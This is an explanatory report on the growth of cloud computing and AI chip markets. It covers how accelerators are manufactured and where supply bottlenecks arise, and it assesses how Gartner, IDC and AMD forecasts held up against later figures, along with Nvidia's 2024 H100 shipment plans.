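# The growth of cloud computing and AI chip markets, and the supply bottlenecks in AI chip production

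## How AI chips are made, sold and rented

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Most AI chips sit in data centres owned by hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The main hyperscalers are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, most of which also rent computing capacity to others. Since 2023 buyers have wanted more AI chips than the industry could make, and cloud growth now depends on a handful of factories, most of them in East Asia.

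### Cloud computing and its layers

A cloud customer rents computing over a network instead of owning the machines. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists five characteristics of a cloud service. Customers can set up the service without dealing with the provider's staff, reach it over ordinary networks, share pooled hardware with other customers, and use more or less of it as their needs change. The provider also meters their use and usually charges them for what they use.

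Mell and Grance also divided cloud services into three layers by how much the provider runs. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processors, storage and networks and installs its own choice of software, including the operating system. An AI company that rents ten thousand GPUs to train a model is typically buying IaaS. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also runs the operating system and programming tools, and the customer supplies the application. With software as a service (SaaS), the provider runs the application too, such as web-based email, and the customer controls little beyond a few settings.

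Estimates of the size of "the cloud market" depend on which of these layers they count, and people quoting them often don't say which. The largest estimate below is about 24 times the smallest. *Global Public Cloud Spending to Surpass $1 Trillion in 2026* (Minonne, 2026), a forecast from the research firm IDC, counts all the layers, and software makes up more than half of the total. Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) covers infrastructure, platforms and hosted private clouds (cloud systems that a provider runs for a single customer), but not finished software. Its total was $500 billion for the twelve months to June 2026. Gartner (2026) forecast $287 billion for infrastructure alone in 2026, up from $222 billion the year before. For rented infrastructure optimised for AI, Gartner (2026) forecast $42 billion in the same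 year.

Some of that spread could come from differences in the four research teams' methods, but one firm's figures also vary widely by layer. A Gartner table for Australia, printed in techpartner.news' *Gartner* (2026), puts total public cloud spending in 2026 at A$33.6 billion, including A$16.4 billion for software, A$10.0 billion for platforms and A$7.1 billion for infrastructure. Using the total as a measure of spending on rented machines would overstate it by a factor of almost five. Differences in method matter much less. For the third quarter of 2025, Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Hits $102.6 Billion* gives a headline figure of $102.6 billion, and Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase* gives $106.9 billion, which is 4% higher. Synergy includes hosted private clouds and Omdia's definition does not list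 them, which may explain part of the gap.

Cloud figures also don't measure how many AI chips are in use, because they count only what customers pay. Google, for example, trains and runs its own models on TPUs that no outside customer rents.

Customers rent mostly from three companies. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy data showing that customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, of which Amazon took 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. The "neoclouds" are smaller, younger companies, such as CoreWeave, that make their money mainly by renting out AI chips. SpaceX and Anthropic, which both develop AI models, entered the top ten providers that quarter for the first time. Anthropic is also a buyer in this market, as the largest customer for Amazon's Trainium chips.

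### What an AI chip does

Most of the computation in a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each produces a table with a million entries. Each entry takes about 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions, so the whole calculation takes about two billion operations. No entry depends on any other, so a chip can divide the work among all its arithmetic units. AI chips devote most of their area to these units, while ordinary processors have few of them and a lot of circuitry for handling varied instructions in sequence.

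A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and engineers rate a chip by how many FLOP it can do per second (FLOP/s). A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. Each request takes far fewer FLOP than training, but popular services get a great many requests.

The rating depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits per number doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Designers have cut the number of bits from 32 to 8 or 4, and have little room to go lower. Buyers accept rising prices because lower precision, denser circuits and better layouts give them more computation per dollar. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000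 in 2022, but the 2022 chip, the H100, did seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

An AI chip's arithmetic units sit idle until data reaches them. Much of the difficulty in manufacturing the chip comes from having to supply that data quickly.

### From the design to the data centre

Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factory. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes a strategy of hiring suppliers for every phase of manufacturing, from making the wafers to testing the finished product. Google outsources part of the design work as well as the manufacturing. It designs the architecture of its TPU, and the chip company Broadcom turns that into a physical layout and orders the chips from the factory. Amazon does more of this work in-house through Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it bought.

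Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures almost all of these designs. Nvidia also lists Samsung as a maker of its wafers, but Epoch AI says nearly all of the world's AI chips pass through TSMC, mostly in Taiwan. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main exception. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it now relies on a separate production chain, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

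TSMC builds the computing part of the chip on an advanced logic wafer, a silicon disc that it later cuts into dies. It prints the circuits layer by layer, using light to project a mask's pattern onto the wafer. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength, so chipmakers print the most intricate layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the rest with older deep-ultraviolet machines. The standard EUV machines resolve features as small as 13 nanometres, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. The "5 nm" and "3 nm" in the names of TSMC's processes identify generations of the technology and do not refer to the size of anything on the wafer.

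Producing the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light is the hard part, because nothing on Earth gives it off naturally. As ASML describes the process, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second, a weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a much stronger pulse heats it into a plasma that gives off the light. ASML, a Dutch company, spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing the technology and is still the only firm that sells EUV machines. Each machine contains over 100,000 components, and ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers, according to a count cited in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). Low, Turner and Dean take the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of when China will produce EUV machines at commercial scale. China has announced progress since then, but Jo (2026), in *China talks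 up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, found it still far behind in October. Memory makers also use EUV machines for their most advanced chips, so a shortage of machines would limit the supply of memory chips as well as logic chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive component of an AI chip, supplies data to the processor. Manufacturers make it by stacking dies of DRAM, which is ordinary computer memory, and joining them with vertical connections that run through the silicon, according to TechTarget's *What is high-bandwidth memory (HBM)?*. A stack usually has 8 to 12 dies. Its speed comes mostly from the width of its connection to the processor. One stack of the HBM3E generation needs more than 1,000 wires to the chip beside it, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, so a chip with eight stacks needs more than 8,000. Three companies make nearly all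 HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Neither a circuit board nor the base of a normal chip package has room for wires at that density. TSMC solves this with CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which is named for the order of assembly. TSMC makes an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that carries only wiring, and sets the computing dies and HBM stacks side by side on it. The interposer then goes onto a conventional base, the substrate. The interposer's wires are only a few thousandths of a millimetre apart, and the contacts under each die are about 40 thousandths apart (Nenni, 2026, *The Chronicle of TSMC CoWoS*). Each die must be placed to within less than a thousandth of a millimetre. Older packaging was a cheap final step, but making an interposer is similar to making a wafer, and a mistake at this stage can waste a finished computing die and the memory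 next to it.

TSMC's *CoWoS®* dates the start of CoWoS volume production to 2012, a decade before the AI boom. TSMC has since added other versions, largely because AI chips keep getting bigger. A lithography machine can print only about 800 square millimetres in one exposure, so the original version, CoWoS-S, joins several exposures into one silicon interposer of up to about 2,700 square millimetres. CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. For the largest packages, CoWoS-L combines such layers with small silicon bridges, used only where the wiring has to be densest.

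After packaging, the chips go to contract manufacturers, which assemble and test the final products. Nvidia names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as manufacturers it uses for this work. H100s were usually sold in servers of eight GPUs. In 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated the price of such a server at about $270,000, including $195,000 for the GPUs. Most GPUs of the next generation, Blackwell, shipped in racks of 72 wired together. Analysts estimate the price of a rack at $2.6 million to $3.5 million. Many chips are sold more than once before they reach the companies that will run them, because Nvidia also sells to server makers, system integrators and distributors.

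Nvidia keeps a large part of the price of its chips. Epoch AI, in the methodology behind its chip sales data, estimates that a Blackwell B200 costs about $6,400 to produce. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2, which has about two thirds of an H100's rated speed, costs Amazon around $4,000. Hyperscalers therefore have a financial reason to design their own chips, but doing so does little to ease the shortage, because Google's and Amazon's chips need the same TSMC wafers as Nvidia's, the same packaging, and memory from the same three companies.

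Nvidia reports that supplies have at times taken more than twelve months to arrive after it ordered them. To secure them, it has paid deposits and premiums and placed orders that it cannot cancel. Much of what Nvidia can ship in a given year therefore depends on orders it placed the year before, based on an estimate of demand.

The chips finally go into a data centre, which has to be ready for them. A single AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so a 72-GPU rack needs about 72 kilowatts for its GPUs, plus power for cooling and networking. Nvidia says its sales could suffer if customers lack data centres, energy or capital.

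### The scarcest input sets the output

A factory cannot make up for missing memory with extra packaging. An AI chip needs fixed amounts of each input, so the number of chips that come out equals the number for which the scarcest input suffices:

output = the smallest of (computing dies ÷ dies per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packaging capacity in chips)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chip needs one computing die and eight HBM stacks. In one month, TSMC can supply 120,000 dies and package 100,000 chips, and the memory makers deliver 640,000 stacks. That is enough memory for only 80,000 chips, so 40,000 dies are left over. If TSMC doubles its packaging capacity, output stays at 80,000. If the memory makers double their deliveries instead, there is enough memory for 160,000 chips, but output rises by only a quarter, to 100,000, because packaging is now the bottleneck.

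Something like this has happened in the real industry, where packaging was the tightest input until early 2025 and then memory took its place. Nvidia describes the same mechanism to investors, warning that trouble with any one component can have a "broader revenue impact" because its products go into data centres that need all their parts.

The rule holds strictly only for a fixed mix of inputs and over a few months. Designers can change the mix, and lately they have put more memory in each chip, which makes memory scarcer. The H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM, and its successor, the H200, carries 141. A million gigabytes of HBM is enough for 12,500 H100s but only about 7,100 H200s. Buyers can also take some inputs from other industries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) distinguishes these inputs from those used mainly in AI chips. Phones and PCs use advanced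 logic wafers too, so an AI chip designer short of wafers can outbid a phone maker. HBM and CoWoS go almost entirely into AI chips, so a shortage of either lasts until someone builds more capacity.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Adding up AI chips by the piece makes little sense when one model does several times the work of another. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated speed:

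H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's rated FLOP/s ÷ the H100's rated FLOP/s)

One H100 has about as much computing capacity as 1.5 Trainium2 chips. Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place, equivalent to roughly 930,000 H100s. A company's market share can differ considerably depending on whether it is measured in chips or computing capacity. By late 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips, but its share of the computing capacity was over 66%.

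The H100-equivalent is a limited unit because it measures only a chip's rated arithmetic speed. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in its memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent despite having 76% more memory. That memory can improve performance a good deal in inference with large models, where the chip often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The unit also leaves out networking, although a training run spread over thousands of chips is slow if they cannot exchange results quickly. The US government had to account for more than arithmetic speed when it restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025. It extended the licence requirement to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips.

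Most designers also do not publish how many chips they sell. Epoch AI calculates sales mostly by dividing revenue by estimated prices, with mixed accuracy. Its model gave a figure of 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs shipped by October 2025, while Huang's figure was 3 million. Its first estimate for Trainium2 was 2.5 million chips, about 1.8 times the number Amazon then disclosed. A total in H100-equivalents is best read as the right order of magnitude with a wide margin of error, particularly for companies other than Nvidia.

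### Growth rates and doubling times

Forecasters usually express growth as a compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that leads from a starting value to an end value:

growth rate = (end value ÷ starting value)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

Minonne expects public cloud spending to double by 2029. That implies growth of 26% a year if the starting point is 2026, or 19% if it is 2025. The forecast's wording suggests 2026 but isn't conclusive.

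For things that grow as fast as AI computing, doubling time is easier to picture. If a quantity multiplies by a factor f every year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln f

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. Growth of 2.5 times a year gives 12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.916, or 9 months. Growth of 3.3 times a year gives 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.194, or 7 months. Two months may sound like a detail, but after three years the slower quantity has multiplied by about 16 and the faster one by 36. (Growth of 2.5 times means an increase of 150%, and press reports mix the two up fairly often.)

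The formula can also be used to calculate a growth rate from a doubling time. The cloud market, as measured by Synergy, took eight quarters to double, an average of 41% a year. It grew 55% in the second of those two years, so it must have grown only about 29% in the first. The average doesn't show this acceleration, and a forecaster who projects it forward will underestimate growth for as long as the acceleration lasts.

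Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Total installed capacity grows at the same pace only once this trend has lasted long enough that older chips make up very little of the total. If quarterly additions levelled off, installed capacity would keep rising as long as additions exceeded retirements.

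## Market forecasts made in 2023 and how they turned out

In 2023 research firms expected spending on public cloud services to grow by about 20% a year. Their forecasts for 2024 came within a few per cent of later totals for the same services. Also in 2023, AMD, a chip designer that competes with Nvidia in GPUs, expected the market for AI accelerators to grow by 50% a year, and six months later raised that to 70%. Both of AMD's forecasts were too low, the first by a wide margin, even though AMD sells accelerators and had an incentive to forecast a large market.

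### How forecasters arrive at a number

A top-down forecast starts from a total that is already tracked, such as company spending on information technology, and estimates the share that will go to one product. For example, using invented numbers, if IT budgets total $5 trillion and grow 5% a year, and the share spent on cloud services rises from 12% to 16% in three years, cloud spending rises from $600 billion to $926 billion. If the share reaches 18% instead, cloud spending rises to $1.04 trillion. Total budgets change slowly, so most of the uncertainty is in the share. The method suits products that replace something companies already buy, as cloud services replace companies' own servers. It was less suited to AI chips in 2023, because they had no settled place in anyone's budget.

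On a call with investors in January 2024, Matt Ramsay, then an analyst at TD Cowen, asked AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, how the company had arrived at its figure for 2027. Her answer, recorded in Insider Monkey's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. (NASDAQ:AMD) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, outlined a bottom-up forecast, which multiplies the number of units by the price. She expected the number of chips sold to grow by a large double-digit percentage, and each chip to cost more because it would carry more memory and come from a more advanced manufacturing process. AMD had asked its customers how many training clusters they planned and how big, and it thought inference would overtake training within a couple of years. Su added that she didn't know how precise the figure was.

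She gave no numbers for units or prices, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly such assumptions compound. Two million chips at $25,000 each make a market of $50 billion. If unit sales grow 40% a year and the price 20%, the market grows 68% a year (1.4 × 1.2 = 1.68) and reaches $398 billion after four years. Customers' plans are evidence only of demand. When a product is scarce, sales depend on how much the factories can make, which a forecaster has to estimate separately.

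The simplest method is to take the market's present size and extend a growth rate:

value after n years = starting value × (1 + growth rate)^n

Long market projections are very sensitive to the assumed growth rate. In December 2023, AMD estimated that year's AI chip market at $45 billion. Growing at 50% a year, it would reach $769 billion in 2030. At 55% it would reach $967 billion, which is 26% more, and at 70% it would reach $1.85 trillion. An error in the starting value matters less, because a start that is 10% too low makes the result 10% too low however long the projection runs. Raising the growth rate by about a tenth also makes less difference in a slower-growing market. A $500 billion market reaches $1.59 trillion after seven years at 18% and $1.79 trillion at 20%, a difference of 12%.

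### Cloud spending in 2024

In April, Gartner (2023) forecast that customers would spend $724.6 billion on public cloud services in 2024. In November, Gartner (2023) lowered the figure to $678.8 billion. In November 2024, Gartner (2024) put the year's total at $595.7 billion. By these headline figures, the April forecast was 22% too high and the November 2023 forecast was 14% too high.

Nearly all of that gap comes from changes in what Gartner counted. Its April total had six categories. Gartner had dropped cloud management and security services by November 2023, and business process services, in which a provider runs a whole task such as payroll for the customer, by November 2024.

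| Spending in 2024, $ billion | Forecast of April 2023 | Forecast of November 2023 | Estimate of November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (IaaS) | 195.4 | 182.2 | 169.8 |
| Platforms (PaaS) | 170.4 | 176.5 | 171.6 |
| Software (SaaS) | 232.3 | 244.0 | 250.8 |
| Remote desktops | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| **These four together** | **601.6** | **605.9** | **595.7** |
| Business processes | 71.1 | 72.9 | not counted |
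| Management and security | 51.9 | not counted | not counted |
| **Gartner's total** | **724.6** | **678.8** | **595.7** |

For the four categories in all three releases, the April forecast was 1% too high and the November forecast 2% too high. Gartner's forecast for comparable categories rose slightly between April and November, but the total fell by $46 billion because Gartner removed a category worth $52 billion. Gartner probably removed the business process category between May and November 2024, because in May Gartner (2024) still expected $675.4 billion for the year.

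That 1% error is small because larger errors offset each other. The April forecast was 15% too high for infrastructure and 7% too low for software. Gartner's 2026 figures show infrastructure spending growing 25.3% to $222.2 billion in 2025, which implies a revised 2024 figure of about $177 billion and reduces the April forecast's infrastructure error to 10%.

Gartner also revised its figures for years that had already ended when it made the forecasts. Between April and November 2023, its figures for 2022 rose by 4% to 7% in each of the three main layers, possibly because it moved some management and security spending into them. These revisions are larger than the error in the four-category total. Gartner's forecast was close, but it is impossible to tell whether it was off by 1% or 4%.

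In April 2023, Gartner forecast that spending on rented infrastructure would grow 30% in 2024, but in November 2024 it estimated growth of only 21%. The AI boom was just beginning, and rented AI infrastructure was still too small to affect the total much. Gartner's latest figures imply that customers spent about $7.7 billion on it in 2024, or 4% of all infrastructure spending. Cloud totals also leave out the chips that hyperscalers use for their own models, so a forecaster could have missed the AI boom completely and still predicted 2024 cloud spending correctly.

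IDC counts more, so its totals are larger. In August 2023, IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Public Cloud Services is Forecast to Reach $1.35 Trillion* forecast that spending would reach $1.35 trillion in 2027, growing an average of 19.9% a year over five years. Software applications made up about 40% of the total, according to a summary by IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society. IDC expected infrastructure to grow 23.5% a year and platforms 27.2%, so it must have expected software to grow more slowly.

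IDC's 2023 forecast that public cloud spending would reach $1.35 trillion in 2027, growing 19.9% a year, implies about $783 billion for 2024. *Worldwide Spending on Public Cloud Services is Forecast to Double* (2024), from BizTechReports, gives IDC's later estimate for 2024 as $805 billion, which makes the implied figure about 3% too low. The forecast's true error is probably smaller, because IDC expected growth to slow a little towards 2027, so its figure for 2024 would have been higher than a constant rate implies. In 2024 IDC also expected spending to double by 2028, which again implies about $1.35 trillion in 2027. For 2026, the 2023 forecast implies $1.13 trillion. IDC's current forecast that spending will "surpass $1 trillion" that year is too imprecise to show whether the market is growing as fast as IDC predicted in 2023.

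Comparing one firm's forecast with another firm's total is meaningless. IDC's figure for 2024 is 35% larger than Gartner's, so Gartner's April forecast was 22% above Gartner's own later figure but 10% below IDC's.

### AMD's estimates of the accelerator market

In June 2023, AMD gave its first widely quoted estimate of the total addressable market for AI accelerators, meaning the yearly sales that all suppliers could make together. SiliconANGLE's *AMD launches new Instinct MI300X AI chip to take on Nvidia’s GPUs* (2023) quotes AMD CEO Lisa Su as expecting the market to grow from "something like $30 billion" that year to more than $150 billion in 2027, at over 50% a year.

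AMD raised those numbers in December, when it launched the chip. Its estimate for 2023 rose to $45 billion, according to Reuters' *AMD forecasts $45 billion AI chip market this year* (2023), which meant the June estimate had been a third too low even though the year was already half over. Wccftech's *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate* reports that the 2027 figure rose to $400 billion and the annual growth rate to 70%. (At exactly 70%, the market would reach only $376 billion. Reaching $400 billion takes 73%.) The larger starting value multiplied the 2027 estimate by 1.5, and the faster growth multiplied it by nearly 1.8.

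The next revision had a higher headline figure but may not have raised the forecast. On a call in October 2024, Su said the market would grow more than 60% a year to $500 billion in 2028, PC Gamer reported. That is consistent with a market of $45 billion in 2023. Growing at a constant rate from there, the market would reach about $309 billion in 2027, well below the $400 billion AMD had forecast ten months earlier. Either AMD had lowered its forecast for 2027 without saying so, or it now expected growth to slow to 25% in 2028. By June 2025, Su expected the market to exceed $500 billion in 2028 (King, 2025, *AMD says new chips can top Nvidia’s in booming AI chip field*).

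| Date of estimate | Market size | Yearly growth | What AMD counted | Implied size in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | over $150 billion in 2027 | over 50% | accelerators | $67 billion |
| December 2023 | $400 billion in 2027 | 70% | accelerators | $134 billion |
| October 2024 | $500 billion in 2028 | over 60% | accelerators | $118 billion |
| June 2025 | over $500 billion in 2028 | not given | accelerators | – |
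| November 2025 | over $1 trillion in 2030 | not given | accelerators, CPUs and networking | – |
| July 2026 | $1.4 trillion in 2030 | over 45% | accelerators | $200 billion (AMD's own figure) |

The implied sizes in the first three rows assume constant growth between the start and end values.

In November 2025 AMD forecast a market of more than $1 trillion by 2030. CRN Asia's *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to double-digit share* points out that the earlier $500 billion forecast covered only accelerators. The new figure also includes ordinary server processors (CPUs) and networking parts, so the increase is not a doubling of the same market.

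In August 2025 Nvidia spoke of $3 trillion to $4 trillion by the end of the decade, and that December a moderator at an investor conference asked AMD why its own figure was so different. AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, replied that AMD counted only the kinds of chips it could sell, and not racks, cables or the data centres themselves (AMD transcript, *Barclays Annual Global Technology Conference*, 2025). Ramsay, by then working for AMD, added that a forecast of all data centre spending would include water and cement. He thought the estimates grew at about the same rate, whatever they counted.

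AMD went back to a separate figure for accelerators in July 2026. In slides for its annual AI event, AMD (2026) showed the accelerator market growing from about $200 billion in 2025 to about $1.4 trillion in 2030, and server CPUs from $26 billion to $220 billion. A press release from the same event, AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), gives about $2 trillion for 2030, but that total also includes chips for PCs and other devices outside data centres. Su repeated both figures to investors in August, according to CRN's *AMD Q2 Earnings*. Futurum Group's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* quotes her conceding at the July event that the old forecast of $500 billion for 2028 "looks conservative". At a constant growth rate, AMD's new forecast implies about $640 billion for 2028.

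### Scoring AMD's forecasts

The fairest comparison is for 2025, because AMD has published its own estimate of the accelerator market's actual size that year, $200 billion. Assuming steady annual growth, AMD's June 2023 forecast implied a third of that figure, and its December 2023 forecast about two thirds. To reach $200 billion from $45 billion in 2023, the market must have grown by about 111% a year, compared with the 70% AMD had expected. If AMD privately expected faster growth in the early years than in the later ones, its forecasts for 2025 were closer than these figures suggest. The June forecast was still too low, since the market passed its 2027 value of $150 billion two years early.

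AMD's forecast of a $400 billion accelerator market in 2027 is harder to judge because that year has not begun. Nvidia alone reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, an annual rate of about $430 billion. That revenue includes networking, which AMD's forecast excludes. If networking made up a fifth of it, a share assumed here for illustration, the rest would be about $344 billion a year.

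Nvidia's $344 billion excludes other companies' chips. Hu expected custom designs such as Google's TPUs to take 20% to 25% of the market. If Nvidia accounted for all the rest, the whole accelerator market would be running at $430 billion to $460 billion a year, before counting AMD's own GPUs. But Nvidia sells more of the complete system than AMD includes in its estimate, so the true figure could be somewhat lower. The market has probably reached the size AMD forecast for 2027 about a year early.

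AMD's latest numbers make its December 2023 forecast look better than that. If the market grows at a constant rate from $200 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030, it will reach about $436 billion in 2027, only 9% more than AMD predicted. Nvidia's revenue suggests that this path is too low for the next year or two, and AMD may well expect most of the growth to come early. Still, the December forecast was reasonable by the standards of 2023, unlike the June estimate made six months earlier.

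AMD's forecast was further off than Gartner's cloud forecasts partly because it looked four years ahead, while Gartner's looked one or two. But AMD also did worse over two years, as its December 2023 forecast path was a third below the actual figure for 2025. Cloud spending comes from a very large number of customers, many paying for software they already use. A few hyperscalers buy most AI chips, so a change in their plans changes the whole market.

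### The seller's interest in a large market

A company that sells AI chips benefits if people believe the market will be enormous, as PC Gamer remarked when it reported the $500 billion estimate. AMD had particular reason to talk about the market's size because its own share was small, and a small share of a huge market can still justify a high stock price. In December 2023, it expected to sell $2 billion of AI chips the following year. When AMD announced its $1 trillion market forecast, it also set a target of more than 60% yearly growth for its data centre business.

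Investors knew AMD had a motive to forecast a large market, and they discounted its numbers. Su recalled in November 2025 that many of them had told her $500 billion seemed too high. But doubting AMD's forecasts for that reason would have made their own estimates less accurate. An outside forecast that SiliconANGLE published in June 2023 was no more accurate than AMD's. Patrick Moorhead of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy expected accelerators for hyperscale clouds to be a $125 billion market in five years. His figure covers a narrower market, but AMD's estimate for all accelerators had reached $200 billion after two and a half years.

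Sellers also have a reason to restrain their forecasts, since a forecast that nobody believes won't help the share price. AMD's method probably mattered more than its incentives. It based its estimates on customers' plans, which kept growing. AMD then raised its figures after the market had grown, so the revisions followed events more than they predicted them. In July 2026, Su said such estimates are hard to make and will probably be wrong, according to GamesBeat's *AI accelerator market will grow 45% CAGR to $1.4T by 2030*.

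The $1.4 trillion forecast for 2030 could still be too high, even though earlier forecasts were too low. Those low forecasts all came from one company during one boom. The current forecast also depends on a much larger increase in spending. It requires buyers to spend another $1.2 trillion a year by 2030, while the June 2023 forecast required another $120 billion a year by 2027. The market would reach about $900 billion in 2030 if growth from 2025 averaged 35% a year, and $1.8 trillion if it averaged 55%.

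Investors could not have learned from an accurate market forecast which companies would make the sales. AMD's data centre revenue reached a record $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). That figure includes server CPUs and is about 8% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter.

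## Nvidia's plan to ship up to 2 million H100 chips in 2024

On 23 August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia planned to ship between 1.5 million and 2 million H100s in 2024, up from about 500,000 in 2023. Nvidia very probably shipped more than planned. Epoch AI estimates that it sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024, a third more than the top of the range.

### A target Nvidia never announced

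Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Reportedly Triple Output of Compute GPUs in 2024* attributes the 2024 figures to three unnamed people familiar with Nvidia's plans. Earlier in August, the Financial Times had put 2023 shipments at about 550,000, most of them for American technology companies. It cited insiders linked to Nvidia and TSMC, and Nvidia declined to comment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Sell 550,000 H100 GPUs for AI in 2023* (2023).

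Nvidia reported its quarterly results on the same day as the second story. Huang told investors that supply would "substantially increase for the rest of this year and next year", but the company gave no long-term projections, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia dispels fears about running out of chips during AI boom* (2023). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 2 million was a production schedule, a sales goal or the most Nvidia's suppliers could make. AIwire's *Nvidia H100* (2023) points out that it is also unclear whether the 550,000 included the H800, a slower H100 for the Chinese market.

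The range was at least plausible to people who followed the supply chain. In July 2023, *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, had projected that Nvidia would increase shipments to more than 400,000 H100s a quarter, or 1.6 million a year. This is weak confirmation, because the report and the newspaper may have drawn on sources at the same suppliers.

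### The shortage of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, companies rushed to train and run similar models, and most of them wanted the H100. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023) reports that by August 2023, Microsoft's and Google's clouds were effectively full for customers seeking hundreds or thousands of H100s, and Amazon's was nearly full. Pascal interviewed executives at cloud companies, most of them anonymously. A start-up ordering 5,000 GPUs could expect 2,000 to 4,000 of them after four or five months and the rest after about six.

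Buyers in the United States paid around $30,000 for an H100 on a plug-in card, and some in China paid as much as $70,000. Asia Business Daily's *Will Nvidia Rise Further Next Year* reported prices of $40,000. Nvidia's eight-GPU server cost about $460,000, including $100,000 for mandatory support, and other manufacturers charged $300,000 to $380,000 for theirs. Tae Kim of Barron's estimated that an H100 cost Nvidia $3,320 to make.

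Nvidia allocated chips to each customer based on more than price. It wanted to know who would use the GPUs that cloud companies ordered, and Pascal found that a cloud company could get extra chips by bringing in an end customer that Nvidia liked, typically a well-known brand or a promising start-up. Paying more up front also helped. Pascal's sources suspected, without proof, that Nvidia favoured cloud companies that did not design competing chips. CoreWeave, in which Nvidia had invested, had booked 35,000 to 40,000 H100s, while Google's cloud had about 25,000.

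The shortage delayed products as well as research. OpenAI postponed models that could handle images and versions that could accept longer texts, according to Patel and colleagues. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was so short of GPUs that "the less people use our products the better". Microsoft rationed GPUs among its own employees, one of Pascal's anonymous sources said. Switching to AMD was difficult because AMD had few GPUs to sell and most AI software relied on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. One cloud executive thought converting the software would take about two months, long enough for a competitor to launch first, though an engineer thought it would take far less time.

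Pascal estimated that the main buyers might want about 432,000 H100s, worth $15 billion. He called his inputs guesses and warned that he had counted some chips twice, once for the cloud company and once for its tenant. The total was still probably too low. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia sold about 680,000 H100s in the second half of 2023, and the shortage continued into 2024. Because of the shortage, some companies ordered GPUs before they needed them, fearing they would miss out. These orders can disappear once supply improves, so a waiting list is a poor guide to how many chips buyers will eventually use.

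### What 2 million H100s require

An H100's computing die has an area of 814 square millimetres. A round wafer 300 millimetres across has about 87 times that area, but some space is wasted at the edge, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 65 whole dies fit. Two million dies would take about 31,000 wafers.

Some dies have defects, so the true number of wafers is higher. On advanced processes, 50% to 85% of dies typically pass testing, and large dies pass less often than small ones, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of chip components. If 70% pass, 2 million H100s need about 44,000 wafers.

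Nvidia's plan required 31,000 wafers over the year, about 2% of the 1.8 million that TSMC could make in that time on its 5 nm family of processes. Tom's Hardware called this a sizeable fraction of TSMC's output on those processes, but that is true only relative to a single month's output of about 150,000 wafers. Weak sales of phones and PCs had also left TSMC's 5 nm lines running at less than 70% of capacity, and the idle part could have made the dies for all 2 million H100s in about a month.

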